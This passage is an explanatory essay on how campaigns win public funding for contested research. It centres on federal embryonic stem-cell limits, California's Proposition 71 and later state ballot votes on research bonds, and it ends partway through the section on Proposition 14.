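# How advocacy campaigns win public money for contested research

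## How contested research is funded and what federal limits do

Research is contested when people dispute its public funding on moral, political or scientific grounds. The best-known American example is research on human embryonic stem cells. When the federal government pays for little or none of this work, supporters sometimes seek public money from state voters, state legislatures, or members of Congress who can steer an agency's budget. The most famous success is Proposition 71, the 2004 ballot measure that gave stem-cell research in California $3 billion.

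### The ordinary route

Federal agencies pay for most basic research in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), with a budget of about $47 billion, covers medicine, and the National Science Foundation covers the other sciences and engineering. Scientists apply for grants, other scientists judge the applications (peer review), and the agency funds as many of the best as its budget allows. States usually fund only their universities' research facilities and programs of local importance, as Donna Gerardi Riordan explained in *Research Funding via Direct Democracy*, a 2008 essay in Issues in Science and Technology.

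Congress sets the agencies' budgets one year at a time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025), research money typically comes through 9 of the 12 regular appropriations bills, through supplemental bills, or through stopgap measures that keep agencies open when the regular bills are late. Sometimes the stopgaps fail too, and federal appropriations lapsed in October and November 2025. NIH later had to grant extensions for the lost time, according to Seger's *Recent NIH Policy Actions of Interest* (2026). Peer review's role in choosing grants is also insecure. Business Standard's *Trump seeks to bring US health-research funding under his control* (September 2026) reported that the president had given instructions to draft an order creating a board that would decide which NIH grants receive money.

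Opponents of a field can use the yearly spending bills against it. Agencies need these bills, so a condition attached to one, called a rider, can pass without much debate on its merits. But a rider binds only the federal money in the bill. Scientists may continue the same experiments if a company, a charity or a state pays for them, and a state may not need a large budget to outspend Washington. NIH spent about $39 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, while California's measure promised an average of $300 million a year. States can also restrict research themselves, and by 2005 Arkansas, Iowa, Michigan and the Dakotas had restricted parts of this research.

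### The embryonic stem-cell limits

Stem cells are cells that have not yet specialized. Those in a very early embryo can turn into almost any of the body's 200 or so cell types. Researchers take them from an embryo about five days old, usually one left over from fertility treatment, and removing them destroys the embryo. The researchers then grow the cells into a "line", a population that keeps dividing and that laboratories can share for years.

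Many people who oppose abortion think it is wrong to destroy embryos for research, even if the cells later help patients. Supporters point to possible treatments for diabetes, Parkinson's disease and spinal injuries, and to what would otherwise happen to the embryos. In 2004 more than 200 members of the House of Representatives wrote to President George W. Bush that some 400,000 frozen embryos would probably be destroyed if the couples did not donate them. Opponents also object to federal funding because it makes taxpayers who think the research is immoral help pay for it.

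The federal government was refusing to fund embryo research before scientists isolated human embryonic stem cells. In the late 1970s, regulations required an ethics board to review any federally funded research on in vitro fertilization. The health department dissolved the board in 1980, so no proposal could be approved until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. The next year, an NIH panel recommended funding some embryo research, including, under limited conditions, research on embryos created for that purpose. President Clinton refused to fund the creation of embryos for research, and NIH began to write rules for research on embryos left over from fertility treatment.

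Congress stopped this work in January 1996 with the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a rider named after two Republican representatives. It forbids the health department to spend its appropriations on creating embryos for research, or on research that destroys embryos, discards them or knowingly exposes them to more than a set level of risk. The House never voted on the rider separately. According to Kearl's *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996*, the House Appropriations Committee had already approved it, and it reached the floor inside a spending bill that Congress hurried through after two government shutdowns. Congress has renewed it year after year.

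Nobody had yet isolated a human embryonic stem cell when the rider passed. Two American groups announced in November 1998 that they had done so, using money from the Geron Corporation, a private company. Their success raised the question of whether the rider also covered work on cells that somebody else had already extracted. Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, concluded in January 1999 that it did not, because a stem cell is not an embryo and cannot grow into one. NIH could therefore fund research on the cells as long as other money had paid for extracting them. It issued guidelines on that basis in August 2000, but the new Bush administration put the process on hold in April 2001, before NIH had funded any project.

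Bush announced his policy on August 9, 2001. It allowed federal funding for research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, "where the life and death decision has already been made", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001). The embryos had to be left over from fertility treatment, and the donors had to have given informed consent without payment. Research on lines from newly destroyed embryos got no federal money. Bush was the first president under whom federal money reached the field, so the common description of his policy as a ban is only half right. But his policy replaced Clinton's more generous rules, which had set no cutoff date.

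The federal limit was tighter than first announced. The White House spoke of more than 60 stem cell lines and NIH at first listed 78, but only 21 proved usable, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *Stem Cell Research*. Scientists found these lines harder to work with and less genetically stable than newer ones. A laboratory that wanted to use newer lines had to make sure no federal money supported the work, and some research groups built duplicate laboratories to keep it separate from their federally funded research.

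The policy's effect on the amount of research is less clear. American output in the field fell 35 to 40 percent short of the expected level in 2001 to 2003 and recovered later in the decade. *Voting on Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Stadelmann and Torgler, 2017) cites work that found no significant effect, because the research moved to states and countries with more favorable rules and funding. The two findings could both be right if relocation took a few years, though relocation still harmed the places that lost the scientists.

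President Obama revoked Bush's policy on March 9, 2009. The White House's *Executive Order 13505* (2009) allowed NIH to support embryonic stem-cell research "to the extent permitted by law". That law included the Dickey-Wicker rider, which a president cannot repeal and which Congress renewed two days later. NIH's new guidelines therefore dropped the 2001 cutoff but, as before, allowed federal money only for using the cells, not for extracting them.

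Two scientists who worked on adult stem cells sued, and a judge halted the funding for about two weeks in 2010. The D.C. Circuit then sided with NIH, reasoning in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012) that "research" in the rider could mean either a single project or the whole chain of work back to the embryo, and that NIH had reasonably chosen the first meaning. Because the court did not require NIH to read it that way, the funding depends on who runs the agency.

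In January 2026, NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines while it considered whether other kinds of cells could replace them (NIH, 2026). The 503 lines already on its list remain eligible for funding. In the same week, NIH stopped funding research that uses fetal tissue from abortions. The first Trump administration had restricted that research in 2019, and the Biden administration had lifted the restrictions in 2021 (Fierce Biotech, *NIH imposes full ban of aborted fetal tissue in research*).

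### Prohibition, cut and neglect

A field can go short of federal money in three ways, and advocates do not always keep them apart.

A prohibition bars the agency from funding the work, no matter how good the application is or how much the agency's budget grows. Supporters have to change the rule or find other money. They can point to the rule's date and text, and usually to a politician responsible for it.

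A general budget cut takes money from many fields at once, so supporters of one field have allies in all the others but also compete with them for whatever Congress restores. President Trump's request for fiscal 2026 proposed such a cut, with research spending 6 percent below the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 update, but Congress largely kept the money in place.

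Neglect leaves research unfunded without a rule, and perhaps without a decision, because an agency never invites proposals on a subject or its reviewers rank them low. Neglect is the hardest case to prove, because the reviewers may have been right. A prohibition can also look like neglect. After the ethics board was dissolved in 1980, officials failed to appoint a new one, and because the regulations required a board, the result was a prohibition. A House committee later called it a "de facto moratorium".

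Advocates use the phrase "funding gap" for research that they say goes unfunded. An outsider can check this claim against the rule when funding is prohibited, but when advocates complain of neglect, the size of the gap depends on how much funding one thinks the field deserves.

### Four routes to dedicated money

In a ballot initiative, citizens bypass the legislature by drafting a law and gathering enough signatures to put it to the voters. Only some states allow this, and there is no national version. The sponsor, the person or organization that pays for most of the campaign, often writes the text, including the rules for who will hand out the money. Riordan objected that voters then judge one cause without weighing it against water, energy or anything else the state might fund. Her objection has merit, though supporters of a field that the usual process has shut out will hardly see that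 process as a neutral alternative.

A legislative referral also ends with a popular vote, but legislators write the proposal, so it needs support from both the legislature and voters. New Jersey was planning a referral in 2005 for a $230 million stem-cell research bond, according to *Follow the Money* (Russo, 2005).

A legislature can fund research without a popular vote by appropriating a stated sum for a budget period, as Connecticut did when it approved $100 million for stem cells in 2005. It can also add a new source of revenue. An Illinois bill of that year would have raised about $1 billion over a decade from a surcharge on cosmetic surgery. A $25 million bill in Maryland failed by one vote, and a program that does win funding needs a new appropriation when the money runs out.

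An earmark reserves part of a larger budget for a named purpose. In fiscal 2004 Congress set aside $10 million of its health spending for a national bank of blood stem cells from umbilical cords, which can be collected without destroying embryos. A soft earmark, a passage in the report accompanying a spending bill, urges an agency to fund a subject without legally requiring it. Agencies have reason to comply because the committees that write these reports also write the next year's budget. Such passages are routine, and the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) has a table of those directed at that agency in a single year. Advocates also need to distinguish both kinds of earmark from an authorization, a law that permits Congress to spend up to some amount later but provides no money itself.

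### How a bond spreads the cost

Initiatives and referrals for research often rely on general obligation bonds. The state borrows from investors and repays them with interest out of general tax revenue. If it borrows a sum P at a yearly interest rate r and repays it in n equal yearly installments, each installment is

P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)).

According to Russo, California was projected to borrow $3 billion and repay about $6 billion over 30 years. That averages $200 million a year, which implies an interest rate of roughly 5.2 percent if the state borrows everything at once. An appropriation for the same program would have taken $300 million a year from the budget for ten years. In practice, a state sells the bonds in batches as it needs the money, so the first payments are even smaller.

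The doubled total that opponents like to quote exaggerates the burden, because money paid in 2034 is worth less than money paid in 2004. With inflation at 3 percent, thirty payments of $200 million are worth about $3.9 billion in the prices of the starting year. A better objection is that taxpayers may still be paying for a research program twenty years after it ended with nothing usable, whereas a bridge is still there while they pay it off. Supporters can reply that if the research produces treatments, the people who benefit will mostly be those later taxpayers.

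### Six proposed conditions

The history of stem-cell funding suggests six conditions under which a campaign for dedicated money succeeds. These conditions still need to be tested, and some may be unnecessary.

1. A visible funding gap. People can see what the federal government will not pay for, and preferably why.
2. Identifiable beneficiaries. Patients and their families are the obvious case. Even the White House, while announcing its limits in 2001, mentioned diseases that afflict some 128 million Americans.
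3. A committed sponsor, with the money for a campaign and the patience to see it through.
4. Weak or divided opposition. Republican governors disagreed about stem cells: Arnold Schwarzenegger endorsed California's measure, while Mitt Romney of Massachusetts accepted research on embryonic cells but not cloning to obtain them.
5. Financing that postpones the cost, as a bond does.
6. Institutions ready to spend the money. William Brody, then president of Johns Hopkins University, doubted that smaller states could match rigorous peer review, and the Stanford scientist Irving Weissman, who had campaigned for California's measure, worried that so much money might end up in second-rate projects.

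The first and fourth conditions are in tension because a moral objection strong enough to produce a federal prohibition usually comes with organized opponents, who can also campaign in the states.

There are several kinds of evidence for these conditions. Case histories show who did what and in which order, but a single victory cannot show which of its features mattered. Comparisons of ballot votes include defeats, though the votes are few and differ in state, year, amount and wording all at once. Accounts of lobbying can trace a request into a budget, but they come disproportionately from winners, who have reason to take the credit. Statistical studies covering many diseases or many years can better separate lobbying from other influences, but a persistent problem is that groups may lobby hardest where funding was already likely.

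Survey respondents can approve of research without giving anything up. Votes are closer to a real decision, which is why Stadelmann and Torgler studied a Swiss referendum on stem cells, but voting to permit research is different from voting to pay for it. Evaluators can count the grants, papers and clinical trials that a program paid for, but it is much harder to establish what the same scientists would have done without the money.

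## California's Proposition 71 of 2004

In 2002 California became the first state to pass a law permitting stem-cell research, but legislators later blocked a billion-dollar measure to pay for it. Supporters then asked voters for three times as much through Proposition 71, which passed in 2004.

### How the measure reached the ballot

Irving Weissman of Stanford traced the effort to a 2002 report on cloning from the National Academy of Sciences. According to the report, scientists could move the nucleus of a patient's cell into an egg, grow stem cells from the result, and watch the patient's disease develop in the laboratory. The technique is called somatic cell nuclear transfer, though supporters usually call it therapeutic cloning. The film producers Janet and Jerry Zucker, who have a child with diabetes, asked Weissman to teach them about stem cells, which led to an advocacy group called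 CuresNow. According to Russo, State Senator Deborah Ortiz then suggested that California pay for the research NIH could not. Ortiz had become interested in stem cells when her mother developed ovarian cancer, as Pew Charitable Trusts reported in *Embryonic stem cell debate bursts onto state level* (2004).

Robert Klein, a real-estate investment banker who specialized in affordable housing, turned the idea into a ballot initiative. His 14-year-old son had juvenile diabetes. According to a Stanford Law School profile, Klein read about the disease and its treatments, decided that stem cells offered the best chance of a cure, wrote the measure, and gave $3 million to the campaign. He had relevant experience, having helped to win $1.5 billion in federal money for diabetes research and spent six years on the board of California's housing finance agency.

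In PBS's *California places stem cell research proposition on ballot*, Klein said he wanted to "get around the crippling effect of the restrictions" that Bush had placed on NIH. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2003), which advises California's legislature on the budget, put federal spending on all types of stem-cell research at just over $180 million in fiscal 2002, about three-fifths of the average yearly spending under Klein's measure.

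The campaign reported collecting 1.1 million signatures and needed 598,105 valid ones, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 71, Stem Cell Research Initiative (2004)*. The measure qualified by early June 2004, and would have qualified even if officials had rejected 45 percent of the signatures.

### Coalition, money and advertising

More than 70 patient groups supported the measure, including the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation and the Alzheimer's Association, as Lytal (2020) recounted in *California's biggest stem cell experiment*. Even a voter with no interest in cell biology might well have a relative with one of the diseases these groups represented. The coalition also included 22 Nobel laureates and two actors whom voters knew as patients, Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, and Christopher Reeve, who was paralyzed.

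Accounts of what the campaign cost range from about $25 million to $35 million. The best-documented figure comes from *Taking the Initiative* (2006), in which the Institute on Money in State Politics, a research group, used campaign committees' state filings to count $25.6 million in contributions for the measure and almost $665,000 against it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Proposition 14 Update* puts spending at $35 million. Both figures could be right, since a committee can spend borrowed money and the Institute's totals leave out some other income, such as interest, but $9 million is a large gap to explain that way. The $25.6 million figure is safer, but it measures contributions, and the campaign may have spent more.

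By the Institute's count, supporters raised about 38 times as much as opponents. Their total came to $3.65 per yes vote and less than 1 percent of the $3 billion they won. The venture capitalist John Doerr gave $2 million, and eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pamela gave $1 million. New York residents gave nearly $1.7 million. Conservative Christian organizations gave the opponents nearly $300,000.

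Most of the broadcast advertising came from supporters. By the end of August they had reported $10.7 million in donations, compared with their opponents' $75,000, and their spokesperson Fiona Hutton promised a "very aggressive paid media campaign" for the fall, according to California Healthline's *Campaigns for, Against Measure To Fund Stem Cell Research*. In one television advertisement, Fox told viewers that the measure "could save the life of someone you love." A brochure mailed to voters promised the state a return of at least 236 percent on its investment.

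The scientists were more careful, and Weissman and others warned in dozens of talks that the research might be slow. Weissman told the journal Science that when public relations people talked about cures, he answered that "you can't say that without qualifications." Far more voters presumably saw the advertisements than heard the talks.

A Field Poll in August found voters almost evenly divided, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *California Voters Divided in Support of Ballot Measure*. A Los Angeles Times poll in September found a majority of likely voters in favor, according to Reuters' *Calif. voters lean toward stem cell measure* (2004), but another poll in October showed only a narrow lead. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger endorsed the measure on October 18, although his own Republican Party opposed it. Voters passed it on November 2 with 59.05 percent of the vote (7,018,059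 to 4,867,090).

Support rose from an even split to 59 percent, but this is only weak evidence that the advertising worked, because different pollsters asked the questions and undecided voters eventually had to choose. Schwarzenegger endorsed the measure when it was already ahead, so his endorsement may have done more to widen the margin than to decide the result.

### What each clause was for

Klein's text fills more than eight pages of small print in the California State Controller's Office's *Text of Proposed Laws*. Some clauses helped win the vote, others protected the money afterwards, and several did both.

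Proposition 71's opening findings list a dozen conditions, from cancer to Huntington's disease, and estimate that about half of California's families have a member who could benefit. They attribute a "critical funding gap" to the federal government. A later clause required the new agency to give high priority to stem-cell research that was unlikely to get enough federal money, and barred it from funding other categories of research that NIH already supported. This addressed taxpayers' concerns about why California should fund research that was the federal government's responsibility. But the measure made an exception for any "vital research opportunity" recommended by two-thirds of the members voting on the agency's grant review group. The agency could therefore keep spending if a later president lifted the federal limits on stem-cell funding.

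The state could sell at most $350 million of Proposition 71 bonds in any calendar year from 2005, though it could carry unused borrowing over to later years. The limit slowed the growth of the debt, a useful selling point in a state with a chronic deficit.

The drafters also postponed the cost. Until the end of 2009, the state would pay the interest out of the borrowed money, so the general fund would pay nothing. Supporters could then tell voters that for the first five years the program would not compete with schools or health care. But some of the $3 billion would go to lenders instead of laboratories, and taxpayers would later pay interest on money borrowed to pay interest.

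The measure added to the state constitution "a right to conduct stem cell research", including research on cells from leftover embryos and from nuclear transfer. A future legislature that opposed the research could not simply ban it, as some other states had banned parts of it. Congress still could, since federal law overrides a state constitution. The same article barred the agency from funding reproductive cloning, the attempt to create a cloned child, which gave the campaign an answer to the most frightening charge against it.

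Proposition 71 amended the state constitution to make the agency's money available "without regard to fiscal year" and to forbid the legislature and the governor to use it for anything else. Opponents in California would therefore have no yearly spending bill to which they could attach a rider like Dickey-Wicker.

*The board.* The measure created CIRM and put a 29-member board, the Independent Citizen's Oversight Committee, in charge of it. The seats went as follows:

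- five executives from University of California campuses with medical schools
- four from other California universities
- four from nonprofit research institutes
- four from life-science companies
- ten patient advocates, for conditions including spinal cord injury, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and HIV/AIDS
- a chairperson and a vice chairperson, whom the board elects

Patient groups and universities thus had a stake in passing the measure and defending it later. Elected officials chose most of the board's members, but only from these categories. The board also brought expertise that a new agency lacked. Its weakness was that many members worked for institutions that would apply for the money. The measure barred them from decisions on grants to their own employers but let them vote on grants to other nonprofit institutions in the same field. Patient advocates could vote on research into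 diseases that affected their own families.

The chairperson needed a record of successful stem-cell advocacy, experience with state and federal legislation, and the qualifications for one of the patient seats. Experience with bonds was desirable. Probably few Californians fit this description as well as Klein, and the board elected him unanimously in December 2004.

Only the 15 scientists on the 23-member grant review group could score applications for scientific merit, and they came from outside California to avoid conflicts of interest. The group made recommendations to the board, which made the final decisions. This gave voters some assurance that scientists would judge the quality of the research, though patient advocates on the review group could also vote on its recommendations.

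The agency could spend up to 10 percent of its money on research buildings, and it had to favor projects that would be ready within two years. The grants would have been hard to use without laboratories free of federal money. Institutions normally had to raise at least 20 percent of a building award from other sources. The measure also required prevailing wages for construction workers and told the agency to encourage buying from California suppliers, which probably helped win support from unions and local businesses.

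Legislators could not change the statutory parts of Proposition 71 before 2007. After that, a change needed the votes of 70 percent of the members of each house and the governor's signature, and it had to help the state's stem cell agency pursue its purposes. Thirteen of the 40 state senators could therefore block a change. Legislators could not use this procedure to change the bond provisions, and changing the constitutional article would require another statewide vote.

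The amendment rule kept out friendly legislators as well as hostile ones. Riordan pointed out in Issues in Science and Technology that some of the legislators who later pressed the agency hardest on audits, egg donation and patents had been early supporters of stem-cell research. She singled out the chair of the senate's health committee, a post Ortiz had held during the campaign. Ortiz had helped start the effort but now had little say over the result.

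### The opponents

The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, Focus on the Family and the California Pro-Life Council all opposed Proposition 71, which would pay both for extracting cells from embryos and for making embryos by nuclear transfer. A mother named Murray explained the religious objection to Pew Charitable Trusts, saying that "life starts at conception" and that she believed embryos "are lives". She did not oppose all uses of stem cells, and had saved cord blood after her child was born. For someone who holds this view, the parents' consent does not answer the objection, nor does the fact that a clinic would have discarded the embryo anyway.

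The debate over cloning during the campaign was confusing. Hutton told Christianity Today that the technique was "not cloning embryos" and described it as coaxing an unfertilized egg to multiply. The egg is unfertilized, since no sperm is involved, but the procedure produces an early embryo with the same genes as the person who supplied the nucleus. In theory, that embryo could develop into a baby if a doctor implanted it in a uterus. Opponents therefore had reason to call the technique cloning, although supporters were right that the measure prohibited funding for cloning babies.

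Yet the opponents hardly used their moral argument in public. Their statement in the official voter guide barely mentioned it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morality Goes Mum in Stem-Cell Fight*. Their main committee called itself Doctors, Patients and Taxpayers for Fiscal Responsibility. Republican Senator Tom McClintock said the measure "might be commendable, but it is wildly irresponsible", as California Healthline's *Measure To Fund Stem Cell Research Could Have Nationwide Implications* reported. Focusing on cost was sensible, since voters who favored the research might still balk at the debt. It also meant voters who shared the bishops' objection heard little about it from the main campaign.

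A different group of critics wanted the research and disliked the measure. The Center for Genetics and Society, a nonprofit organization that follows human genetic technologies, called Bush's policy unnecessarily restrictive and asked for more federal money with stronger regulation. Its *Assessment of Proposition 71* (2004) raised several objections:

- A constitution should protect basic public rights, and no state had ever made one research topic into such a right.
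- People close to the likely recipients would control the money. Universities, research institutes and companies held 17 of the 29 seats. In Britain, by contrast, at least half the members of the embryo research regulator had to be neither doctors nor scientists in the field.
- $300 million a year was too much for one young field. California's breast cancer research program, which the Center called the largest state research effort in the country, had awarded $15 million a year.
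- The agency would write its own rules on consent and human subjects, whatever other state laws said.
- Nuclear transfer needs many eggs, which would expose women to medical risk and might tempt poorer women to sell them.

The Center's strongest objection was to the board. The voting rules barred members from deciding on grants to their own universities, but all the universities still shared an interest in large grants on easy terms. No seat was reserved for a member of the public without ties to research or a disease group.

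Some of the other objections were overstated. The Center warned that the state could not redirect money to more promising research outside the stem-cell field, but the "vital research opportunity" clause allowed the agency to do so. The agency also had to start from NIH's January 2003 standards on consent and human subjects, although it could modify them. The proposition prohibited paying donors more than their expenses, which addressed the concern about selling eggs but not the one about medical risk.

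The California Nurses Association and the Green Party also opposed the measure. *CGS's campaign website opposing Proposition 71*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, lists many newspapers that opposed it too, including the Sacramento Bee, the San Diego Union-Tribune, the Fresno Bee and the left-wing San Francisco Bay Guardian. The Sacramento Bee's editorial recommended funding the research "by normal process", which must have seemed unconvincing to people who had just seen that process fail in both Washington and Sacramento.

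The opposition was broad, but it had little money and its members wanted incompatible things. The bishops could not campaign for better-regulated embryo research, and pro-choice critics had little regard for Focus on the Family.

### Thirty-five months without bonds

The board first met in mid-December 2004, when CIRM had no office, staff, grant rules or income. Klein hoped to award the first research grants by May 2005, but opponents went to court before CIRM awarded any.

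By the spring of 2005, two lawsuits were holding up the bonds. The California Supreme Court declined to hear them in March but left the plaintiffs free to start in the lower courts, according to Gibbs in *The California Gambit*. The California Family Bioethics Council filed a third suit in July. The Life Legal Defense Foundation, an anti-abortion organization, represented two other plaintiffs, the anti-tax groups People's Advocate and the National Tax Limitation Foundation.

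The lawsuits delayed the money even though the plaintiffs lost at trial. San Francisco Weekly's *Onward, Christian Lawyers* (2005) explained that the state attorney general's office was wary of approving the bonds while cases were pending. Few investors would lend on good terms while a court might still declare the borrowing illegal. After the trial judge ruled for CIRM in 2006, the plaintiffs' lawyer Dana Cody said the delay had already achieved some of her side's aims, because the state had spent no tax money on the research for a year and a half (The Scientist's *California stem cell program is legal*).

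In the meantime, Klein raised $5 million from private donors for CIRM's first year of operations and then $45 million through "bond anticipation notes". The state would repay the buyers only if it eventually sold the bonds, so their money would become a donation if CIRM lost in court. CIRM used the notes to pay for training grants, starting in April 2006. Its opponents sued over the notes as well.

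In July 2006, Schwarzenegger lent CIRM $150 million from the state's general fund, one day after Bush vetoed a bill that would have relaxed the federal limits. Klein's text had provided for both notes and state loans before bonds went on sale. A less experienced drafter might well have left them out, and the agency would have had much less to spend while it waited for the bonds.

The appeals court upheld the measure in February 2007 in *California Family Bioethics Council v. California Institute for Regenerative Medicine*. California's courts resolve reasonable doubts in favor of an initiative, so the plaintiffs had a hard case to make. They lost on each of their main arguments:

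- An initiative may cover only one subject. The judges found that the conflict-of-interest rules and the clause on other vital research were closely enough related to stem-cell funding.
- The plaintiffs said that the official voter guide had misled voters about the finances. The judges disagreed, because the guide had described the benefits to the budget only as possibilities.
- The state constitution forbids giving public money to bodies outside the state's control. The judges held that the state did control CIRM, since elected officials appointed or nominated most of the board and the agency had to meet public accounting rules.
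- The rules on conflicts of interest were consistent with state law.

The judges decided whether voters were allowed to create such an agency and expressly left aside whether it was wise, so their ruling did not show that the board was well designed. They also observed that the litigation had interfered with the program for more than two years, according to JURIST's *California appeals court upholds stem cell research program* (2007).

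The state supreme court refused to hear a further appeal in May 2007. In October, 35 months after the vote, the state sold the first $250 million in bonds. The delay barely reduced CIRM's borrowing power, because the unused part of each year's $350 million limit carried over. But it used up most of the period in which bond money could cover the interest. That period ended in December 2009 whether or not the state had sold any bonds, so taxpayers were spared interest payments for a little over two years, not the five the campaign had advertised.

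### What one success can prove

Proposition 71 passed without the legislature's help, in a state with serious budget problems, and against the advice of many of its newspapers. BayBio, a biotechnology trade group, stayed neutral. The state had no agency that could hand out the money, so the campaign had to invent one. This one success shows that a campaign can win a vote without any of these forms of support, though their absence may have caused problems later. For example, legislators who had been cut out were quick to criticize the new agency, CIRM, which also needed time to hire staff and write rules.

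The case is much less useful for testing the six proposed conditions, because all six were present to some degree. Supporters could blame the president for the funding gap, and millions of voters knew someone who might benefit. Klein had money and persistence. His opponents were divided and poorly funded, the bonds postponed the cost, and California already had some of the best research universities in the world. One cannot tell which conditions mattered, or whether four would have been enough.

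Two other measures on the same ballot suggest that the $25 million Klein's campaign raised was not enough by itself to win a majority. Supporters of Proposition 70, which concerned tribal casinos, raised $30.1 million and got 23.7 percent of the vote. Supporters of Proposition 68, a rival gambling measure, raised $26.9 million and got 16.2 percent, after giving up in mid-October.

Casino measures such as Proposition 68 are a poor comparison for Proposition 71 because they offered voters no cures and had rich opponents. One committee raised $32 million to defeat Proposition 68 alone. Proposition 71 may have won because people liked the cause, or because almost nobody paid to argue against it. Telling these explanations apart would require a popular research measure that faced well-funded opponents, or one with no wealthy sponsor.

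## Comparing ballot votes on research money from 2006 to 2026

California's 2004 stem-cell bond passed with a wealthy sponsor, so it did not show whether such a bond could win without one. In 2007, New Jersey voters rejected a stem-cell bond that had no wealthy sponsor. It was the only defeat among the seven votes in this table.

| Measure | Public money | Placed on the ballot by | Money for and against | Federal funding at the time | Result |
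|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri, 2006 (stem cells) | None | Initiative | Very large campaign in favor | Bush's limits in force | Passed narrowly |
| New Jersey, 2007 (stem cells) | $450 million bond | Legislature | About $600,000 for | Bush's limits in force | Failed, 47.2% yes |
| Texas, 2007 (cancer) | $3 billion bond | Legislature | – | No limit on the field | Passed |
| Texas, 2019 (cancer) | $3 billion bond | Legislature | – | No limit on the field | Passed |
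| California Proposition 14, 2020 (stem cells) | $5.5 billion bond | Initiative | $19.7 million for, $1,350 against | Main limit lifted in 2009 | Passed, 51.1% yes |
| Texas, 2025 (dementia) | $3 billion from general revenue | Legislature | – | No limit on the field, but cuts to many grants | Passed |
| California Proposition 38, 2026 (immunology) | $8.4 billion bond | Initiative | $71.2 million for, $11,990 against, by October 22 | Cuts to grants in many fields | Passed, 57.1% yes in a partial count |
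| California SB 895 (all sciences) | $7.5 billion bond | Legislature | – | Cuts to grants in many fields | Vote due in March 2028 |

### New Jersey's defeat

On November 6, 2007, New Jersey voters rejected, by 696,068 votes to 622,725, the legislature's proposal to borrow $450 million over ten years for stem-cell research. The measure had seemed likely to pass. New Jersey had authorized stem-cell research in 2003 and was the first state to spend public money on it. Reynolds (2007), in *Stem Cell Research in New Jersey*, pointed out that residents supported abortion rights by two to one and had approved every statewide ballot question for 17 years. One poll found voters in favor of the bond by 57 percent to 36, and a later one by 47 to 38, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question Two (2007)*.

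Support in New Jersey finished at 47.2 percent, almost exactly where the later poll had put it, while opposition rose from 38 percent to 52.8 percent. Nearly all the undecided voters seem to have voted no or stayed at home. Supporters spent about $600,000 over two months, or 96 cents per yes vote, and afterwards blamed the loss on their own overconfidence. In California, the 2004 campaign raised $3.65 per yes vote, and support had grown before election day.

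Most commentators blamed the bond's defeat on New Jersey's $33.5 billion debt. Max Pizarro, a political analyst, told The Christian Science Monitor in *State initiatives* that it failed because of the state's $3 billion deficit. People on both sides named taxpayer fatigue as the main cause, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Voters also rejected another measure that day that would have added to the debt. But they approved $200 million for open spaces, and California had passed its much larger bond in 2004 despite its own chronic deficit.

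Supporters did not have a good answer on cost. A Rutgers University study estimated that the $450 million would add about $360 million to the state's output and $27 million to state and local tax revenue. The study also estimated $1.6 billion in added output, but that figure included $270 million for research buildings that the legislature had already approved. Voters might reasonably have concluded that New Jersey was already supporting stem-cell research and could continue to do so without the bond.

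Marie Tasy of New Jersey Right to Life explained the defeat in moral terms, saying voters had recognized that the research involved human cloning and killing. Her group and Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, both opposed the bond, and conservatives in the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll opposed it by 57 percent to 32. But moderates favored it by 47 to 38, and the same moral objection existed earlier, when supporters were 21 points ahead. The objection probably contributed to the November defeat without being the main reason.

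Wise Young, a Rutgers neuroscientist who campaigned for the research, blamed low turnout for the bond's defeat. According to his county figures, reported in Walbaum's *Death Of New Jersey Stem Cell Bill Result Of Several Factors*, only about 10 percent of registered voters took part in Hudson and Essex, which supported the bond, compared with more than 40 percent in Cape May, which opposed it. Statewide turnout was 25.5 percent, down from 36 percent in 2005. At the 2005 rate, roughly 540,000 more people would have voted, and reversing the result would have required about 57 percent of them to vote yes. That is possible, but Middlesex County, home to Rutgers and the new stem-cell institute, also voted no, by 52 percent to 48.

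Young also said opponents had spent millions on advertising while supporters had spent a few hundred dollars. His figure for supporters is far too low, so there is little reason to trust his figure for opponents.

Debt seems to have been the main reason people voted no, and the supporters' small campaign did little to address voters' concern about it. Governor Jon Corzine, a Democrat, was the bond's most prominent donor, but he gave only $150,000 to $200,000, depending on the account, compared with the $3 million Klein had given in California.

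### Missouri without money, Texas without controversy

Missouri's voters amended their constitution in 2006 to protect embryonic stem-cell research, but gave it no money. Supporters tried to turn the debate to economic benefits. Most voters still treated it as a moral question, and the amendment passed only narrowly after a very expensive campaign, according to Reynolds. Opponents could not complain about borrowing, as California's opponents had, so they were left with the moral argument, and they nearly won with it. This suggests that the cost of a research measure is not always its biggest political problem. However, Missouri is more conservative than California or New Jersey, and a research bond might have done worse there.

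Texans approved $3 billion in bonds for cancer research on the same day that New Jersey voters rejected a $450 million bond measure. Both measures came from a legislature, went to voters in an odd-year election and relied on borrowing, so none of these features alone can explain New Jersey's defeat. The obvious differences are the states' finances and the fields of research. Few people object to cancer research, and NIH already pays for much of it.

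Texas voters approved another $3 billion in cancer bonds in 2019. In 2025 they approved $3 billion for a dementia research institute, to be paid from general revenue instead of borrowing. The Texas votes show that the public will spend heavily on research into a feared disease even when there is no federal prohibition. They provide little evidence about contested fields, since nobody had to persuade Texans that cancer research was morally acceptable.

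### Proposition 14, after the federal limit

By 2020 the original argument for CIRM was much weaker. NIH had been funding research on newer embryonic stem-cell lines since 2009, and by late October 2020 it had spent about $321 million on embryonic stem cells that year, according to *Californians Asked to Pony Up for Stem Cell Research* (Bluth, 2020). That was more than eight times its 2005 spending. CIRM, meanwhile, was running out of money and had stopped accepting applications for new projects in July 2019.

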